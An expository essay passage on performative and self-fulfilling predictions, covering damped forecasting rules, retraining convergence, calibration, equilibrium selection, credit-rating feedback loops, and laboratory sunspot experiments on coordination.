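In practice people's habits also change. Geiger and colleagues prove that if habits drift at random and nothing else disturbs the outcome, a forecaster with α = 1/(1 − b) is right on average every day. From each outcome she can work out exactly what the self-fulfilling forecast would have been that day, which is also her best guess for the next day. If the outcome also depends on luck, this α makes her respond to luck as if habits had changed, and she may do better with a smaller α.

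### The cafeteria trial

Geiger and colleagues tried the damped rule in a campus cafeteria with around 400 diners a day. A web app, used by 15 to 45 people a day, showed a forecast of the queue at different times of day. The forecast changed every morning. It came from the damped rule for one 35-day period and from a plain average of the queues on earlier days for another. The mean squared error was 69.56 with the damped rule and 74.25 with the average. Comparing the square roots of these, the typical miss was about 3 percent smaller with the damped rule.

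This is weak evidence. The methods ran in separate periods, so a change in the menu or the exam timetable could account for such a small difference. Choosing the method at random each week would have made that less likely. The two figures also lack margins of error. Geiger and colleagues claim only "empirical hints" that their method works, and they measured the forecasts' accuracy, not whether anyone waited less.

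A plain average damps overshooting too, which also makes the comparison less direct than it looks. Adding the tenth day's outcome to an average of nine moves it a tenth of the way towards that outcome, so averaging is the damped rule with an α that shrinks every day. In the gym example, it gives forecasts of 60, 35, 53.8 and 50.6 percent. After many days the average hardly moves, so it can't adjust to changing habits. The damped rule may have done better in the cafeteria for that reason alone, as it might have done with the weather. Roughly nine in ten diners never opened the app, so diners' overall reaction to the forecast was probably weak.

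### Retraining

Engineers update many prediction programs by refitting them to recent data. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the predictions affect those data. In *repeated retraining*, engineers put a program into use, collect the data that follow, and replace the program with the version that would have fitted those data best. If the program announces a single number and the engineers judge it by squared error, the best fit is the average outcome, so retraining is the damped rule with α = 1.

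Their convergence condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity, s, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the program. The other two describe the penalty for errors: c is its smallest curvature, and m is the fastest rate at which its slope can change. Retraining converges to a single performatively stable program if

s × m / c < 1.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable program by at most sm/c. When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, m equals c, so the absolute value of f's slope must stay below 1 by a fixed margin. Banach's theorem, which the proof uses, has the same condition.

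Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. The curvature matters even when people hardly react to the forecast. Suppose the chance of an event is f(p) = 0.5 − 0.1(p − 0.5), and engineers reward their program with the probability it gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, the best forecast is 100 percent when the chance is above one half and 0 percent when it is below. A forecast of 100 percent leads to a chance of 45 percent, so the engineers retrain the program to forecast 0 percent. The chance then rises to 55 percent, so they retrain it to forecast 100 percent again.

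Engineers can also adjust the program a little at a time instead of refitting it completely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that this too can fail for every step size once the sensitivity reaches the limit. For example, no positive step size α works when the slope is 1.5.

Miller and colleagues show that retraining can converge to the worst-scoring forecast of all. If the event happens with probability f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5) after a forecast of p, retraining converges to 50 percent, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.5. Every other forecast scores higher. A forecast of 100 percent, after which the event happens 90 percent of the time, scores 0.8.

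Much of the research still concentrates on stable forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains why they are easier to work with. A forecaster can check that a forecast is stable using only the data that follow it, but to check that it has the best score, she has to compare it with every other forecast, each judged on the data it would have produced.

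The survey also notes that the standard model gives people no memory, so they react to each forecast as if it were the first. This is a serious limitation for a forecaster who learns by trial and error, because her early mistakes could change the reaction she is trying to learn. In Góis and colleagues' game, for example, people lose trust in a forecaster whose record is bad.

### Many learners at once

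Competition brought forecasts closer to the self-fulfilling one when the forecasters knew the reaction function, but it can have the opposite effect when they have to learn it. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners who predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast a price and trade on their forecasts. The outcome moves against the forecasts by an amount that depends on the learners' collective influence, L. Each learner divides a total weight of 1 among several pieces of information and shifts the weights after every round to reduce its error. A learning rate, η, sets the size of the shifts.

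There is one stable set of weights, and the learners converge to it if their learning rates are small enough for a given L. But for any fixed learning rate that they all share, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. In the proof, this happens with just two pieces of information. The system is *chaotic* in the sense of a 1975 paper by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, meaning that there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together again and again but always separate afterwards.

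In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, the stable weight on the first piece of information is 0.7. Near 0.7, each round multiplies the weight's distance from 0.7 by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). If L is 14 and η is 0.01, the multiplier is 0.37, so the distance shrinks. If η is 0.05, the multiplier is −2.15, so each correction overshoots by more than the original distance. Starting from 0.20, the weight then goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34, and it never settles. Adding noise to the learners' data did not stop this.

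A single learner with enough influence can also produce chaos, so total influence matters, not the number of learners. In this model, each new learner adds influence, as a new fund adds capital to a market. A new newspaper that only took readers from existing ones wouldn't add any. The proof also considers learners who all start with the same weights, so they overcorrect in the same direction at the same time. A varied group might be steadier, but the theorem doesn't settle that.

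### Learning from the whole record

In the town where everyone goes out if the forecast turnout is below 60 percent and nobody does otherwise, no forecast comes true. A forecaster who repeats the last outcome alternates between forecasting 0 and 100 percent and is off by 100 percentage points every evening, a squared error of 1. If she had announced 50 percent every evening and the turnouts had been the same, her squared error would have been 0.25.

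This difference is her *regret*, the amount by which her total error exceeds that of the single forecast that would have done best on the outcomes that occurred. A *no-regret* method is one whose average regret per round falls to zero whatever the outcomes are. For squared error, forecasting the average of all past outcomes is a no-regret method. In the town, it gives forecasts of 50, 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50, 57 and 63 percent, which gradually approach 60. The town then fills on about 60 percent of evenings. The average squared error approaches 0.24, and no single forecast would have done better on those evenings.

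Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that this works in general. If a forecaster follows any no-regret method for T rounds and then draws one of her T past forecasts at random each time, her random forecasts are performatively stable, apart from a shortfall of at most her average regret. This holds however people react. For squared error and a single number between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall from averaging is at most (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

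The theorem covers sudden jumps in how outcomes respond to predictions, which the 2020 condition rules out. Farina and Perdomo mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. A small change in a prediction can move a pupil across the cut-off and change her prospects sharply.

Farina and Perdomo also extend the result to several forecasters and to people with memory. This doesn't contradict Piliouras and Yu, because the gradient methods for which Farina and Perdomo prove stability take smaller and smaller steps, while Piliouras and Yu's learners keep the same learning rate.

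However, stability on average is a much weaker condition than f(p) = p. A townsperson who reads a forecast of 60 percent will find the place either full or deserted. For an audience that wants to coordinate, a single self-fulfilling forecast would be more useful, if one exists and the forecaster can find it.

When the forecast is one number and f is continuous, she can find a correct forecast by repeatedly halving the range. She publishes 50 percent, and if the outcome is higher, some correct forecast lies above 50, so she tries 75. Ten forecasts narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point. But this requires observing f(p) itself each time, which she may nearly be able to do for turnout in a large town. For a yes-or-no event, she sees only whether it happened, not how likely it was. If the chance is near 50 percent, she needs about 2,500 repetitions of the same forecast to estimate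 it to within a point or so.

Finding a stable program is harder still when the program has many adjustable numbers. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding even one is *PPAD-hard* when people react strongly, even if they react gradually. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows a fast method. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a stable program exists in many such cases, but it may take far too long to find.

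### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage she announces. She can be calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30 percent of days, she can just announce 30 percent every day. Perdomo therefore asks for *multicalibration*, which requires the forecasts to be calibrated within chosen groups as well, such as weekdays and weekends.

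The 1954 proofs gave no general method for learning a correct forecast from experience. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn to be multicalibrated however people react, even if their reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. The proof uses methods that work even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome that makes the forecaster's error largest, so they also work with any audience.

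One such method comes from Vladimir Vovk and colleagues (2005). The forecaster keeps a list of her past errors, each one the outcome minus the forecast. For every forecast p she might announce next, she adds up these errors, with more weight on those she made when her forecast was close to p. She then chooses as follows:

- If the total at 100 percent is zero or positive, she announces 100 percent.
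- Otherwise, if the total at 0 percent is zero or negative, she announces 0 percent.
- Otherwise the total changes sign somewhere in between, and she announces a forecast at which it is zero.

With this choice, the next error can't add to an existing imbalance near the forecast. The accumulated imbalance therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average imbalance shrinks toward zero.

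If the weight is 1 minus the distance between two forecasts, the method announces 100, 0, 50, 70, 47 and 62 percent in the town, and later forecasts gather around 60 percent. On average they match the turnout, but only if we count forecasts of 59.9 and 60.1 percent as nearly the same. The method passes only tests that vary continuously with the forecast. No method could pass a test that judges those two forecasts separately, because no forecast in the town comes true.

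Perdomo also proves that multicalibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events are performatively stable under squared error, although they can have the worst possible score, as in his earlier example.

### From calibration to equilibrium

Suppose Ann and Ben each privately forecast what the other will do and play a best response to that forecast. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that if the forecasts are calibrated, the long-run record of play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*.

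We can see why from the days when Ann chose slot 0. On each of them, she thought Ben was at most 50 percent likely to be there. If her forecasts are calibrated, Ben was in slot 0 on at most half of those days, so she couldn't have gained by switching to slot 1 on all of them. The same is true for her days in slot 1 and for Ben's choices. This is Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium, except that each player's own choice replaces the mediator's instruction.

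A public forecast leads to a narrower result, because everyone reacts to the same numbers. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proved this in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008). Their players see a public forecast of what everyone will do and choose an approximate best response that varies gradually with the forecast. Let f(p) be the probabilities with which they choose their actions when the forecast is p. On days when the forecast is close to p, the players choose independently, with probabilities close to f(p). Calibration requires what happens on those days to match p, so p must be close to f(p). The public forecast is therefore close to a *Nash equilibrium* on most days. The equilibrium can differ from day to day, so the long-run record of play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria.

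The gradual responses are essential. Suppose Ann and Ben always take whichever slot the other is less likely to take, according to the forecast. A forecaster could announce chances that hover around 50 percent for both, and each would use each slot half the time, but they would switch together and collide every day.

The forecasts in Kakade and Foster's theorem also have to pass an easier test than those in Foster and Vohra's. If people see a forecast before they act, they can make any forecaster fail a strict calibration test, for example by making an event happen exactly when she calls it unlikely. Foster and Vohra's forecasters can avoid this by randomising, because nobody sees their forecasts in advance. A public forecaster needs a test that groups nearby forecasts together.

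Foster and Sergiu Hart made this gentler test the basis of *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018). Their forecasting method uses no randomness, so players who have seen the same past play can compute the same forecast without anyone announcing it. Each player needs to know only her own payoffs. Foster and Hart prove that the players' behaviour is then close to a *Nash equilibrium* in almost every period, whereas Foster and Vohra's result covers only averages over time. As far as anyone knows, such learning can't always be quick. If it were, a computer could quickly find a Nash equilibrium of any game by simulating the players.

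## Which equilibrium does accurate forecasting lead to, and is it a good one?

Players who learn in the way Foster and Hart describe end up close to a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. The newspaper can likewise be exactly right by printing either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of a run, though the bank's customers would much rather it printed 10. Since both forecasts would be accurate, something other than accuracy must determine which one the forecaster chooses. It may be the forecast she starts from, the way small errors grow or shrink, the details of her reward, or what she wants to happen.

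### Better and safer equilibria

In the staying game, a depositor who stays gets 3 if the other stays and 0 if the other leaves, while a depositor who leaves always gets 1. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if everyone is better off in it. The equilibrium where both stay therefore payoff-dominates the one where both leave, since each depositor gets 3 instead of 1.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who made this idea part of a general theory in 1988, also considered which equilibrium is safer when players are unsure what the other will do. In a game like this one, with two actions and the same payoffs for both players, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to take either action. The expected payoff is then 1.5 for staying and 1 for leaving, so staying is risk-dominant too.

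If leaving pays 2, the two standards select different equilibria. Both depositors still prefer the equilibrium in which they stay, which pays each of them 3 rather than 2. But if the other depositor is equally likely to stay or leave, staying pays only 1.5 on average, so leaving is now risk-dominant.

| Payoff for leaving | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant | First forecasts of staying that lead both to stay |
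|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both stay | Both stay | Above 33% |
| 2 | Both stay | Both leave | Above 67% |

The last column shows what happens if a forecaster keeps announcing whatever happened last time. Her first forecast falls on one side of the depositors' threshold, so both make the same choice, and every later forecast repeats the result. If her first forecast is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, both depositors end up staying two times in three when leaving pays 1, but only one time in three when it pays 2. This forecaster tends to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium because more first forecasts lead to it, however much better off people would be in the other one.

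Rewarding accuracy can also favor the worse outcome, because the quadratic rule gives honest forecasts a higher average score when they are close to 0 or 100 percent. If forecasts of a run on another bank were self-fulfilling at both 20 and 99 percent, a forecaster who never published a false number but wanted a high score would publish 99 percent, making a run almost certain. A forecaster who had bet against the bank's shares would do the same, and nobody could tell the two apart from their records.

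### Six neighbours and a flood

Góis and colleagues study this problem in their game about averting a shared disaster, which they adapted from a 2008 experiment on climate change. In a version with six neighbours, each could lose 100 dollars in a flood, which three of them can prevent by paying 20 dollars each. If fewer than three pay, the flood has a 40 percent chance of happening, and anyone who paid has wasted her money.

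If exactly two others will pay, a neighbour who also pays loses 20 dollars instead of an expected 40. In every other case her payment changes nothing, so she pays only if exactly two others are forecast to pay. Suppose the forecaster predicts yes or no for each person, everyone believes the forecast, and the forecaster then predicts that people will do whatever they did last time. There are 64 possible first forecasts.

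| People forecast to pay | Number of such forecasts | People who then pay | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Nobody pays |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | Nobody pays |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | Nobody pays |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | The same three pay |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | Nobody pays |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | Nobody pays |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | Nobody pays |

When the forecast names two people, each of them sees only one other name and keeps her money, while the other four each see two names and pay. The next forecast names those four. Each of them sees three other names and decides she isn't needed, so nobody pays from then on.

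Of the 64 forecasts, 20 hold and the other 44 end with nobody paying. The forecaster finishes with a perfect record either way. But the six people together lose 60 dollars when three pay, compared with 240 on average when nobody does. Everyone, including the three who pay, is better off in the first case.

The good equilibrium here is less stable than the one in which nobody pays. If people are cooperating and the forecaster predicts one payer too many or too few, cooperation collapses within two rounds. If nobody is paying and she mistakenly predicts that one person will, still nobody pays.

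Góis and colleagues prove that larger groups are more likely to fail. Their theorem assumes a single group whose members fully trust the forecast, and a threshold that is a fixed share of the group and more than one person. The forecaster draws a probability at random and names each person with that probability. The number of payers then settles within two rounds. As the group grows, its chance of success approaches zero in proportion to one over its size. If every probability is equally likely to be drawn, the forecaster is equally likely to name any number of people, from none to the whole group. Six neighbours then succeed one time in seven, and a hundred succeed one time in 101.

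A forecast usually succeeds only if it names one particular number of people, and a larger group has more ways to miss that number. In some small groups, a second number also works. With five people and a threshold of three, a forecast that names two people leads the other three to pay, and they go on paying. Naming either two or three people therefore works, so 20 of the 32 possible forecasts succeed.

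The result also depends on the forecaster correcting everyone's forecast at once. She could instead correct one wrong entry at a time, chosen at random, similar to Geiger and colleagues' method for small groups. If she names four people and nobody pays, she removes one name, and the remaining three pay. She cuts five or six names to three in the same way, and if she starts with two names, she adds a third two times out of three. On average, 52 of the 64 first forecasts now lead to success instead of 20. This forecaster aims just as much for accuracy and knows no more about the flood, so the theorem is better evidence against correcting every entry at once than against aiming for accuracy.

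### When only a wrong forecast helps

In the six neighbours' case, the forecaster could have both accuracy and cooperation by naming three people, but sometimes she has to choose between them. In another example from Góis and colleagues, three people are in a row, and each person's group is herself and whoever is next to her. Each end person's group has two members, and both must pay to protect it. The middle person's group has three members, and only two need to pay. Suppose that paying costs 30 dollars and an unprotected person has a 50 percent chance of losing 100 dollars.

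All three groups are safe only if all three people pay. But if the forecast is that they all will, the person in the middle sees that her two neighbours' payments are enough to protect her own group, so she doesn't pay and the forecast is wrong. The only yes-or-no forecast that comes true is that nobody will pay, and that outcome costs each person 50 dollars on average instead of 30.

The forecaster can get all three to pay by understating the chance that one of the people at the ends will. The middle person pays if she thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that exactly one neighbour will pay. Her own expectation is that each neighbour is 80 percent likely to pay, and her trust in the forecaster changes with the record, as Ann's did. If her trust starts at 50 percent, the first five rounds go like this:

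| Round | Forecast chance that one end person pays | Who pays | Middle person's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | Everyone | 16% |
| 2 | 0% | Nobody | 82% |
| 3 | 34% | Everyone | 71% |
| 4 | 29% | Everyone | 53% |
| 5 | 15% | Everyone | 21% |

In the rounds when everyone pays, the forecaster correctly gives the other two people a 100 percent chance of paying. After the first round, the middle person trusts the forecaster too little to be steered again. The forecaster then announces that nobody will pay. This comes true, and it surprises the middle person so much that her trust recovers. Góis and colleagues show that alternating between these two kinds of round is the best policy for a forecaster who wants to protect as many groups as possible and who values each round at 40 to 50 percent of the one before. A forecaster who wanted only accuracy would announce every time that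 nobody will pay. It would be right, and people would trust it more and more.

Góis and colleagues trained neural networks as forecasters to study larger networks of people. In the main experiment, 20 people played 20 rounds on a network where a few members had many connections and most had few. Paying took 20 percent of what a person had, and failure carried a 40 percent risk of losing everything. Trust started at 50 percent. The forecaster saw what everyone had done in the previous round and announced a probability for each person.

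When Góis and colleagues trained the forecaster for accuracy, very few groups succeeded unless the threshold was only 20 or 30 percent of a group. Giving the forecaster information about how people would react made little difference. When they trained it to maximise the number of successful groups, it prevented many of these failures but was less accurate. At a threshold of 50 percent, they also trained it for both aims and found a range of compromises between accuracy and group success. The pattern was similar for 16 people on a grid.

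One type of neural network always gave the same forecast for two people in equivalent positions. It still reached perfect accuracy, because everyone's forecast is the same when nobody pays. But it couldn't promote cooperation, which may require one of two such people to pay and the other not to. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this defect.

These experiments show what is possible but don't establish how likely it is. Góis and colleagues report the best results from 200 passes of training and choose the best of three runs. Training their cooperative forecaster also requires an exact model of how people decide and how their trust changes. When they left the effect on trust out of the training, their measure of cooperation peaked at around 0.4, then fell to around 0.1 and did not recover. No real forecaster has a model of its audience that precise, and no people took part in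 the experiments.

### Ratings that change the risk of default

Rating agencies face a similar choice. An agency grades firms by how likely they are to default, and many loan contracts raise a firm's interest rate if its rating falls. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5 percent of firms reported contracts whose terms depended on ratings.

Suppose an agency gives firms a high rating if their chance of default is below 10 percent and a low rating otherwise. If a firm has a 2 percent chance of default at the interest rate that comes with a high rating, and a 30 percent chance at the rate that comes with a low one, either rating would be accurate.

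*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) analyses this loop in a model where a firm's income fluctuates and its shareholders decide when to stop paying its debts. A low rating raises the interest the firm pays, which leads them to default sooner and so makes the rating accurate. There is always a *soft* equilibrium, with the highest ratings and fewest defaults consistent with accuracy, and a *tough* one, with the lowest ratings and most defaults. The two are the same if interest doesn't depend on ratings, or if income follows a standard random walk in percentage terms, so that every shock is permanent.

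When a firm's income tends to return to a normal level, the two equilibria can differ greatly. In Manso's numerical example, bankruptcy destroys 20 percent of a firm's value. The present value of the expected bankruptcy cost is close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10 percent of the firm's value in the tough one.

A small change in circumstances can also remove the good equilibrium. Suppose bad news adds 5 points to the chance of a run on the bank, whatever the newspaper forecasts, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The lowest correct forecast rises from 10 to 24 percent. If the news adds 6 points instead, the only correct forecast is 100 percent. A minor shock can likewise lower a firm's accurate rating by several grades at once. Manso concludes that a sudden downgrade doesn't prove that the agency was slow to notice trouble.

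Manso considers several practices that could determine whether the soft or tough equilibrium occurs. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Moody's began testing whether firms could survive if a downgrade triggered the penalties in their contracts. A firm that would default immediately under tough ratings fails this test, even if it would survive under soft ratings that were just as accurate. If the agency downgrades every firm that fails, it chooses the worse equilibrium for such a firm, which then defaults as the rating predicted. The test still gives investors useful information, since a firm with two equilibria is more fragile than a firm with one. But it is a mistake to downgrade a firm because of what would happen after the downgrade. Standard & Poor's recognized this problem in 2001, when it wrote, "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It concluded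 at the time that the penalties should usually not affect ratings at all, but this also leads to errors, because firms with such contracts default at different times from firms without them.

Competition between rating agencies can also determine which equilibrium occurs. Suppose two agencies each want to be more accurate than the other, and a firm's interest rate depends on the lower of its two ratings. If both agencies are soft, one can switch to tough ratings, which raises the firm's interest rate and its risk of default. The tough ratings are then accurate and the rival's are not, so only the tough equilibrium remains. If the interest rate depends on the higher rating, the same reasoning leaves only the soft equilibrium. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. Which rating a contract uses may therefore matter more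 than the number of agencies.

Manso proposes that the firm pay the agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives. The agency would still care mainly about accuracy, but if two ratings would both be accurate, it would prefer the one that kept the firm alive. Firms already pay for their ratings, which critics see as a conflict of interest. Manso's argument overcomes that objection only if the fee is small compared with what the agency would lose by being wrong. The evidence is mixed. A 2003 study of corporate bonds found that agencies were motivated mainly by reputation, while a 2010 study found that they gave unduly good ratings to large issuers of mortgage-backed securities, whose business was worth much more to them.

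There is good evidence that ratings affect what firms pay to borrow. When Moody's divided its grades more finely in 1982, bond yields moved in the direction of the new information. The effect of ratings on default is less certain. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* cites evidence that firms appear to respond to downgrades by borrowing less, which should make default less likely. Manso's model leaves out this response because it takes the firm's debts as given. Bankruptcy is also the only loss in the model, and Manso notes that tough ratings could be better if shareholders' investment decisions affected the firm's income.

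### Errors that leave no trace

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are dangerous whether or not a particular outcome is bad, because a forecaster with a perfect record has little reason to ask whether another forecast would also have come true. People normally discover that a method is faulty when its predictions fail, but a prediction that comes true because people acted on it doesn't reveal the fault.

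The main example is software that tells police where crime will be high. Suppose a programming error makes its predictions random, and three police captains use them in different ways. The first sends extra patrols to the predicted areas, the second only changes which officers go there, and the third keeps officers away to spare them stress. Say the same number of offences happens everywhere, but an ordinary patrol records 3 a month and a doubled patrol records 6. The first captain will see twice as much recorded crime in the predicted areas as elsewhere and conclude that the software works. The other two will see that the predictions failed and start looking for the reason.

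King and Mertens describe two feedback loops that can then spread the damage. In a *credibility feedback loop*, the captain relies on the software more and more because it seems accurate. In an *outcome feedback loop*, programmers also feed her crime figures back into the software, so it names the same areas again. In their medical example, doctors withdraw life support from coma patients with a poor prognosis, the patients die, and the doctors never learn how many might have recovered.

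Perdomo gives a mathematical version of this concern. Suppose an inspector compares the real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the published probabilities. If the forecasts are well enough calibrated, the inspector can't tell the two sets apart with any test. The forecaster may be shaping every outcome, yet her record will look like that of someone who predicts well without influencing anything.

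Among the six neighbours, for example, a forecaster who announces every year that nobody will pay is always right, and her data contain no evidence that three people would have paid if she had named them. Where there is time, King and Mertens recommend controlled studies in which some people act without the prediction. Such a study would reveal the fault in the police software. It would help the neighbours less, because it would show only what people do without a forecast, and someone has to publish the better forecast to find out whether it would come true.

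However, a missing error signal matters most when the forecaster has made an error. King and Mertens trace most self-fulfilling predictions to what they call a *process mistake*, treating something as beyond one's influence when it isn't. The police captain makes this mistake about recorded crime, but a forecaster who understands the flood game and deliberately names three people doesn't make it.

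King and Mertens respond to cases like this by arguing that a forecast stops being a genuine prediction once everyone involved knows that its purpose is to bring about what it describes. But at the gym, Ann and Ben can know that the forecaster picked (0,1) over (1,0) to help them, and each still learns from the announcement where the other will be, which is all they wanted from it. We could call the announcement a recommendation instead, and it would be just as accurate. That name would make it clear that the forecaster made a choice and can be asked to defend it.

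### Choosing the better truth

The case for choosing openly is that a forecaster with several true forecasts can't avoid choosing. If she takes whichever one her method reaches, her forecast depends on where the method started, and in the neighbours' case it will probably be a bad one. If she says nothing, people may fail to coordinate at all. Góis and colleagues conclude that caring only about accuracy is not neutral. They link their results to a debate in philosophy between a *mitigation* view, on which forecasters should aim for stable and accurate predictions, and an *appraisal* view, on which we should also judge predictions by their effects. The usual worry about appraisal is that it brings moral judgements into forecasting, such as how to weigh freedom against public health. That worry is much weaker when there are two true forecasts and everyone prefers the same one.

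People don't always agree on which equilibrium is best. All six neighbours would rather have three payers than none, but each would like to be one of the three who don't pay. The forecaster could settle this fairly by publicly drawing three names at random each year. Everyone would then expect to lose 10 dollars a year instead of 40, and those drawn would still do best to pay.

The better equilibrium can also be the riskier one to announce. If the forecaster names three neighbours who will pay and one of them doesn't believe her, the other two lose their 20 dollars and still face the flood. If she announces that nobody will pay, nobody can lose anything by believing her. Similarly, when a depositor can get 2 by leaving, one who believes a forecast that both will stay loses 2 if the other leaves. So a forecaster without an established reputation has a reason to consider risk dominance as well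 as payoff dominance, and perhaps to start with groups where a failed forecast would do little harm.

None of this justifies a false forecast. Góis and colleagues write that deliberately publishing a wrong prediction is unethical, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that gives up accuracy to gain cooperation. In the row of three, the person in the middle is better off paying 30 dollars than facing an expected loss of 50. But she pays only because the forecaster misled her about her neighbour. If she had known the truth, she would have kept her money and been safe. She has a complaint that the six neighbours don't have, because each of them acts on a correct forecast.

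King and Mertens are most convincing on accountability. When a prediction makes itself true, the forecaster can say that she only predicted, and the people who used it can say that they only acted on what was going to happen, so nobody answers for the result. A forecaster who secretly chooses the accurate forecast with the better outcome doesn't solve this problem, and outsiders can't tell her from one who chose for her own profit. She could publish the alternatives, but Góis and colleagues warn that people may ignore such a complicated message, and a bank's depositors might be alarmed to read that a run would have been an equally accurate forecast. It may be safer to publish in advance the rule she will use to choose. A rating agency, for example, could commit to giving every firm the highest rating that would prove accurate, and outsiders could then check whether each rating was accurate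 and whether a higher one would have been too.

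## Do people coordinate on public forecasts in practice?

A forecaster who picks the better of two accurate forecasts still needs people to act on it. Economists have tested this in laboratories, where they can pay people according to the payoffs of a game and choose the forecast at random. Because a random forecast contains no information, if people behave differently after a forecast of High than after a forecast of Low, the forecast itself must be the cause.

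Economists call a random signal of this kind a *sunspot*. The name goes back to William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who thought real sunspots drove the business cycle.

### A forecast decided by a coin

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, set up markets with two equilibrium prices, in which five buyers and five sellers could each trade two units. Each buyer had a high and a low set of values for the goods, and each seller had a high and a low set of costs. If the market price was 150 or more, the high values and costs applied to everyone, and otherwise the low ones did. Traders who expected a high price therefore had a reason to bid high, which produced a high price. Before each trading period, someone flipped a coin in front of the group and announced "the forecast is high" for heads or "the forecast is low" for tails.

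The effect depended on how people traded. In a *call market*, where everyone submits bids and offers at the same moment and a single price clears the market, prices always followed the coin. In a *double auction*, where traders see each other's bids and offers as they arrive, prices followed the coin in only four cases out of nine, according to *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2012). Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, and in a double auction they could try to push the price in their favor. Traders could also learn more about each other from the latest bids than from the coin. Geiger and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes users have no information newer than the forecast.

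The wording seemed to matter too, since traders ignored the announcement when it was "the forecast is sunshine" or "the forecast is rain". A coin can pick an equilibrium only if everyone agrees which equilibrium each side stands for. But Fehr and colleagues point out that the experimenters had first trained the other groups to connect "high" and "low" with prices, and gave the sunshine groups no such training. Either the wording or the lack of training could explain the result.

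Training also makes it harder to interpret an earlier experiment that Ramon Marimon, Stephen Spear and Shyam Sunder published in 1993. A square on each person's screen blinked red in one period and yellow in the next. At first the number of traders alternated in step with the square, which made prices alternate too. After 16 to 20 periods, the experimenters held the number of traders fixed but left the square blinking. In four of the five sessions, people kept forecasting alternating prices. They may have been following the square or just continuing a pattern they had got used to.

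### Random forecasts of a bank run

*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) reports the most direct test of a public forecast. In each of 18 sessions, ten people played depositors in a bank for 50 rounds. In each round, they all chose at the same time whether to withdraw or wait. Withdrawals used up the bank's money, so waiting paid more than withdrawing only if enough of the others waited too. Arifovic and Jiang set the required share at 20, 70 or 90 percent of depositors, with six sessions at each level.

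Before each round, everyone saw the same forecast. In the 70 percent sessions, it was either that three or more people would withdraw or that three or fewer would. Participants read in the instructions that the forecasts were randomly generated and might be wrong. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria whatever the required share, so in theory depositors could have used the forecasts to choose between them in all 18 sessions. The table shows what they did.

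| Share who must wait for waiting to pay | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |
| 70% (four of the six sessions) | 0.4 to 2.1 of 10 | 7.8 to 8.5 of 10 |
| 90% | 8.1 of 10 | 8.8 of 10 |

In the 20 percent sessions, 98 percent of choices agreed with forecasts of few withdrawals, but only 3 percent agreed with forecasts of many. Depositors nearly always waited, whatever the forecaster announced, so the first figure alone doesn't show that they were following her. To measure a forecast's influence, we have to compare what people do after it with what the same people do after a different one.

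By that measure, the forecasts had a large influence only in the 70 percent sessions. In four of these, the group switched between waiting and running as the forecasts changed, for all 50 rounds. The other two groups started the same way. But twice early on, when the forecast was for few withdrawals, too many people withdrew for it to come true. These groups stopped responding to the forecasts after 20 and 26 rounds and drifted into a permanent run.

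The pattern fits the distinction between better and safer equilibria. Everyone waiting is always the better equilibrium, but it is also the safer (risk-dominant) one only if the required share is below 50 percent. At 20 percent, waiting is both better and safer, and people kept waiting even when a run was forecast. At 90 percent, a depositor who waits loses out if even a couple of others withdraw, and a random announcement led hardly anyone to take that risk. At 70 percent, withdrawing is still safer, yet most people waited when the forecast was good. So a forecaster may be able to lead people to a better equilibrium that is somewhat riskier, but not one that is much riskier. The journal version of the study, *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals* (2019), likewise reports strong responses only where people were very unsure what the others would do.

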